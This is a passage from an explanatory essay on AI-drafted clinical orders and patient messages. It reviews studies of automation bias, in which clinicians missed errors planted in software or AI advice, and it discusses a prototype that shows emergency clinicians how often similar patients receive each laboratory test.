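Retyping should catch a slipped digit, but it might not have prevented the UCSF overdose. The resident believed that 160 was correct and would probably have typed it twice. She would have been much less likely to type 6,160 milligrams or 38½ tablets, so retyping works best when the prescriber must enter the total amount the patient will receive. Confusion over units still occurs. In *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, a national survey of Swiss physicians, one respondent described an opioid dosing error in which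 someone mixed up milligrams and milliliters.

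## Orders and messages drafted by AI

A default of 12 tablets is the same for every patient, so a doctor who thinks about it knows that nobody chose it for her patient. AI tools now draft orders and messages for individual patients. Such a draft mentions the patient's symptoms and reads as if someone had considered them, which gives the doctor more reason to trust it.

When researchers planted errors in computer advice, medical students caught about a fifth of the prescribing errors that the software missed, and radiologists misread most of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. In other studies, however, doctors made little use of AI advice that was better than their own judgment.

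### From a recorded visit to a draft order

The tools that record visits were first used to write the doctor's notes. *AI platform reduces paperwork for WashU Medicine and BJC physicians* (Reynolds, 2026) describes a typical one. With the patient's consent, the doctor starts an app on her phone, and the software produces a summary of the visit within about a minute. She can compare it with the transcript and edit it before adding it to the patient's record.

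In February 2026 two EHR companies introduced software that drafts both notes and orders from a patient's visit. Epic, which has about 42 percent of the US hospital market, released a tool that writes the note and "queues up orders based on the conversation", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's AI scribe goes live as EHR giant touts strong adoption*. Oracle extended its existing note-writing tool to draft orders for laboratory tests, scans, prescriptions, follow-up appointments and referrals, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Oracle Health expands clinical AI agent*. Both companies say a clinician must review the drafts.

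These are pended orders, but one visit may produce several, and Oracle's EHR lets clinicians sign all their waiting orders at once. A doctor who signed ten AI drafts that way would be in much the same position as one who signed an order set with ten boxes already checked.

Old defaults can carry over into orders drafted by AI. Oracle's software takes into account the doctor's saved favorites and the hospital's ordering preferences. If a doctor has saved an antibiotic with the wrong duration, the mistake could reappear in a draft that seems tailored to the patient.

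Published research on drafting orders this way is recent. A few months before these releases, Corbeil, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2025) called the problem "unexplored" in *Overview of the MEDIQA-OE 2025 Shared Task on Medical Order Extraction*. They organized what they describe as the first competition to extract orders from doctor-patient conversations, and six teams took part.

*Assessing Large Language Models for Structured Medical Order Extraction* (2025) tested general-purpose language models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on the same task. The models had trouble with times and numbers and occasionally invented content. Larger models did better, and newer ones have probably improved. But wrong times and doses are easy to overlook because they look much like correct ones, and they were also the most common default errors in Pennsylvania's incident reports.

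*Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes both obvious and subtle errors in notes that a recording tool drafted for cardiologists. The tool turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into the Dutch word for plant care, which any doctor would notice. In another draft, it wrote "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient described their cancer history. The cardiologist had given no such advice, but the sentence would look normal in a medical record.

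Recording tools may also affect how much doctors order. Schoenbaum told HealthTech (2026) that orders increased after her organization adopted one. She suggests that doctors may be having more thorough conversations with patients, but says the organization is still trying to find the cause. A tool that drafts orders could also increase them the same way preselected boxes do.

Epic and its customers watch for errors partly by counting the changes clinicians make to drafts, according to Healthcare Dive. A falling count could mean that the drafts are getting better or that clinicians are reading them less. The low opt-out rate for the cancer referral algorithm was ambiguous in the same way.

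### Draft replies to patients

AI-drafted replies to patients' messages have a longer record. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found 23 studies, seven of them in working EHRs. All seven used OpenAI's language model GPT-4 inside Epic's software. The clinician saw the patient's message with a draft below it and could click "Start with Draft" or "Start Blank Reply".

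Clinicians mostly chose the blank reply. They used 12 percent of the drafts in one pilot, 17.5 percent in another and 20 percent in a third. In a follow-up to the second pilot, which added nurses, the rate rose to 35.8 percent. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also reports that use was low and that clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts they used.

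These rates are far below those for checked boxes, probably in part because clinicians had to choose between two buttons. Starting a blank reply took no more clicks than using the draft, although the clinician then had to write it. Many drafts also weren't very good. Clinicians complained about their tone, relevance and accuracy, and every study that compared lengths found the AI's replies considerably longer than those people wrote.

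Clinicians who reject most drafts may still miss errors in the ones they use. Medical Economics reports on a simulation by Biro and colleagues in which primary care doctors handled AI-drafted messages, some with errors. Most of the doctors missed critical mistakes.

Such mistakes can be dangerous. In one study that Hu and colleagues reviewed, radiation oncologists judged that about 7 percent of GPT-4's replies to 100 invented messages from cancer patients posed a risk of severe harm or death. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so current drafts are probably safer. But doctors may check drafts less carefully if they rarely find anything wrong.

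Careful checking also uses up the time that drafts are supposed to save. New York University researchers found that AI drafts cut response times by 7 percent, or about 20 seconds, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. In two of the pilots in Hu's review, the time clinicians spent replying did not change, and in one of them clinicians spent longer reading. Researchers who analyzed 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care doctors concluded that editing an AI reply may take longer than writing one, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026).

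Clinicians in the pilots nevertheless felt less burdened. Choosing what to say may be more tiring than correcting a draft, even if both take the same amount of time.

### Experiments with planted errors

Researchers can measure how well people check a machine's proposals by deliberately making some proposals wrong. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues did this before language models were in use, in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017). They asked 120 medical students in their last two years of training to prescribe for nine invented patients on a simulated order screen. Each patient's drug list contained one clear and potentially harmful error, a drug the students were supposed to leave out.

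For three of the patients, the software gave no alerts. For another three, it correctly warned about the error. For the remaining three, it missed the error and warned about a safe drug instead. The researchers told the students that the alerts were "highly accurate" but sometimes wrong, and to always check them against a drug reference built into the software.

| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Faulty alerts |
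|---|---|---|---|
| Student caught the real error | 50.9% | 91.7% | 22.2% |
| Student left out a safe drug | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Students caught half of the errors without alerts, but only 22 percent when the software missed the error and flagged something else. Neither interrupting the students nor giving them eight drugs to prescribe instead of three made a significant difference.

The design may slightly exaggerate the effect. Every list contained exactly one error, so students who had removed the flagged drug might have thought they were finished. The students were also not experts and had little reason to distrust the alerts, whereas doctors in Birmingham, Alabama, who had seen many useless allergy warnings, dismissed 99 percent of them.

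*Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 practicing radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
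|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists' results are stronger evidence than any of the default studies provide that expertise protects people from a machine's mistakes. When the suggestions were correct, the three groups did about equally well. When they were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still got more than half of the images wrong.

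In 2025, Qazi and colleagues tested whether training in AI was enough to protect doctors from errors in its output. Their trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to receive unaltered recommendations and the other half to receive recommendations with errors inserted in three of the six cases. About 70 percent of participants in each group consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician.

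Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given partly faulty advice scored 73.3 percent. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5 percent of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1 percent with faulty advice.

These averages cover all six cases, so they understate the effect of the errors. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the whole gap came from the other three, where it must have been twice as large:

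90.5 − 2 × (90.5 − 76.1) = 61.7 percent correct

By this estimate, the physicians still reached the right diagnosis in about six in ten of the cases with bad advice. The trial can't show how much the training helped, because every participant received it. It also had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than from being misled. Of these three experiments, only Lyell's can separate those two effects.

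Evidence from ordinary practice is somewhat more encouraging. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases and presumably rejected it in the rest, but 10 percent of the cases led to unnecessary treatment with drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting. This kind of error is relatively easy to check because clinicians learn to read these tracings and have them in front of them.

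### Better with AI, and worse for ignoring it

The same experiments show that correct advice helps. Lyell's students missed 49 percent of errors without alerts but only 8 percent with correct ones. If we count a missed error and a wrongly omitted drug as equally bad, correct alerts prevented about 43 mistakes per 100 cases and faulty alerts added about 86. Software that was faulty in fewer than a third of cases would therefore have reduced mistakes overall, provided the students responded to each alert in the same way. (A mistaken omission might in reality be much less harmful than a dangerous prescription, or more.)

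AI drafts can also improve experts' work. In one study that Hu and colleagues reviewed, eye specialists answered common patient questions with and without GPT-4. The answers they wrote with GPT-4 were of the highest quality, and the specialists said these took less time to write.

Doctors may also make worse diagnoses by rejecting good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, not a significant difference. The model by itself scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, and the physicians who had it gained only about an eighth of that advantage.

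Doctors ignored good advice in Goh's trial but followed bad advice in Qazi's. This may be because the physicians in Goh's trial had a chatbot and had to decide what to ask it, whereas those in Qazi's trial were given a finished recommendation for each case, which is closer to a default. Another possible reason is that doctors can't easily tell good AI advice from bad, so they sometimes reject good advice and sometimes follow bad advice. The trials used different cases and participants, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right.

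Later results are mixed. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance on patient care tasks, and other work suggesting larger benefits when doctors have training in AI. But a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that physicians working with AI did no better than AI alone, according to another Medical Economics article. The article attributes this partly to algorithm aversion, the tendency to override a computer's advice even after hearing that it is more accurate. This tendency is strongest among highly trained experts, according to the article.

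*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with those of doctors who didn't. A statistical classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and the doctors' test orders and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is also good evidence that doctors don't simply copy what AI gives them, but it doesn't show what they would have done with a wrong assessment from the chatbot.

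### Measuring compliance and measuring checking

Most studies of defaults count how often orders match the default. At Hershey, clinicians kept the prechecked platelet test for 59 percent of transfusions, but nobody determined which of those tests patients needed. In planted-error experiments, researchers know in advance which items are wrong, so they can measure checking directly, but the conditions are considerably less realistic.

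| | Default studies | Planted-error experiments |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers vary | The preset value or order | Whether a particular proposal is right |
| What they count | Orders that match the default | Wrong proposals that people catch, or the quality of their decisions |
| Share of proposals that are wrong | Usually unknown | About a quarter to a half |
| Setting | Real patients, often with clinicians unaware of the study | Mostly invented cases or test images, with participants who know they are in a study |
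| Size | Often thousands of orders | 27 to 120 participants in the three experiments above |

It's hard to say whether clinicians would catch more or fewer errors in practice than in a study. Participants who know that researchers are watching may be more careful than usual, and seeing so many errors gives them reason to become suspicious. But they don't know the patients, can't harm anyone, and may have had less practice with the software than a doctor who uses it daily.

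To judge whether AI drafts make orders safer, a hospital needs to know how often the drafts are wrong as well as how often clinicians miss the errors:

wrong orders sent = share of drafts that are wrong × share of wrong drafts missed

Suppose a doctor gets 2 percent of orders wrong when she writes them herself. If 4 percent of AI drafts are wrong and she catches half of those, 2 percent of her orders will still be wrong. If she catches only 22 percent, as the students in Lyell's study did, 3.1 percent will be wrong. But if only 1 percent of the drafts are wrong, she will send fewer wrong orders than before even if she never checks. The rates in this example are invented, except for the students' 22 percent.

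Poor checking makes patients depend on the accuracy of the drafts, though it doesn't prove that a drafting tool does harm. An average error rate can hide a few very dangerous mistakes. In the overdose at UCSF, for example, the error was a single wrong unit.

A hospital could measure how well clinicians check AI drafts in routine use by occasionally inserting a deliberately wrong draft and having the software block it if a clinician signed it. The hospital would have to tell clinicians about the program in advance and make sure the block never failed. The results would still be more informative than a count of edits, because the hospital would know which drafts needed editing.

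### A tool that shows what other doctors order

A planted error must be a proposal that is definitely wrong, but many decisions about tests have no clear answer. For these, a tool may instead show what doctors usually do. *Reducing Unwarranted Variation in Emergency Department Laboratory Test Ordering* (Li, Scowen and colleagues, 2026) examines a prototype of such a tool at a large emergency department in New South Wales, Australia.

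The prototype uses records of more than 8 million emergency visits at 35 hospitals and other facilities. A clinician enters the patient's age, sex, main problem and urgency. For each of the 11 most common laboratory tests, the tool shows how likely similar patients are to get it, at that hospital and across the state. It doesn't draft or preselect anything. The designers planned to show the tool as a small panel beside the order, with nothing to click.

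The researchers interviewed emergency staff and then presented the tool at a forum that included the directors of two other emergency departments. Senior physicians there worried that seeing a figure of 65 percent might be enough to make a junior doctor order a test she would otherwise have skipped. A junior doctor could easily mistake this description of what doctors do for a measure of what the patient needs. At the hospital itself, one clinician thought about 60 percent of patients were getting blood tests and that the right figure was probably closer to 40.

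If the tool had this effect, the effect could also reinforce itself. Suppose 65 of every 100 similar patients get a test, and the display prompts doctors to order it for 7 of the other 35. The rate rises to 72 percent. Once the tool's data include those orders, it will show the next doctor 72 percent, which gives that doctor slightly more reason to order the test.

The interviews partly support this worry. One intern said the tool could remind her to order a common test early, and a triage nurse welcomed it as "recommending what we should order". Triage nurses matter most here because they order most of the department's tests before a doctor sees the patient. Li and colleagues also cite an earlier simulation in which standard admission order sets led to unnecessary tests.

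But the display might also reduce testing. The same intern said she would be less likely to add a test if her hospital ordered it much more often than the rest of the state. Another doctor said the tool would make her ask whether she was ordering a set of blood tests out of habit. The display's effect may therefore depend on whether the number is higher or lower than the doctor expected, just as the effect of a default number of tablets depends on what the doctor would have prescribed without it.

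So far these are only opinions. The study included 15 interviews, but nobody used the tool to treat patients, and the researchers did not measure orders. The hospital still ordered laboratory tests on paper at the time. A trial could show the panel on randomly chosen shifts and compare the orders, but reviewers would also need to judge which tests the patients needed. The state average can't serve as the standard because, as the senior physicians pointed out, a hospital that differs from all the others may be right.
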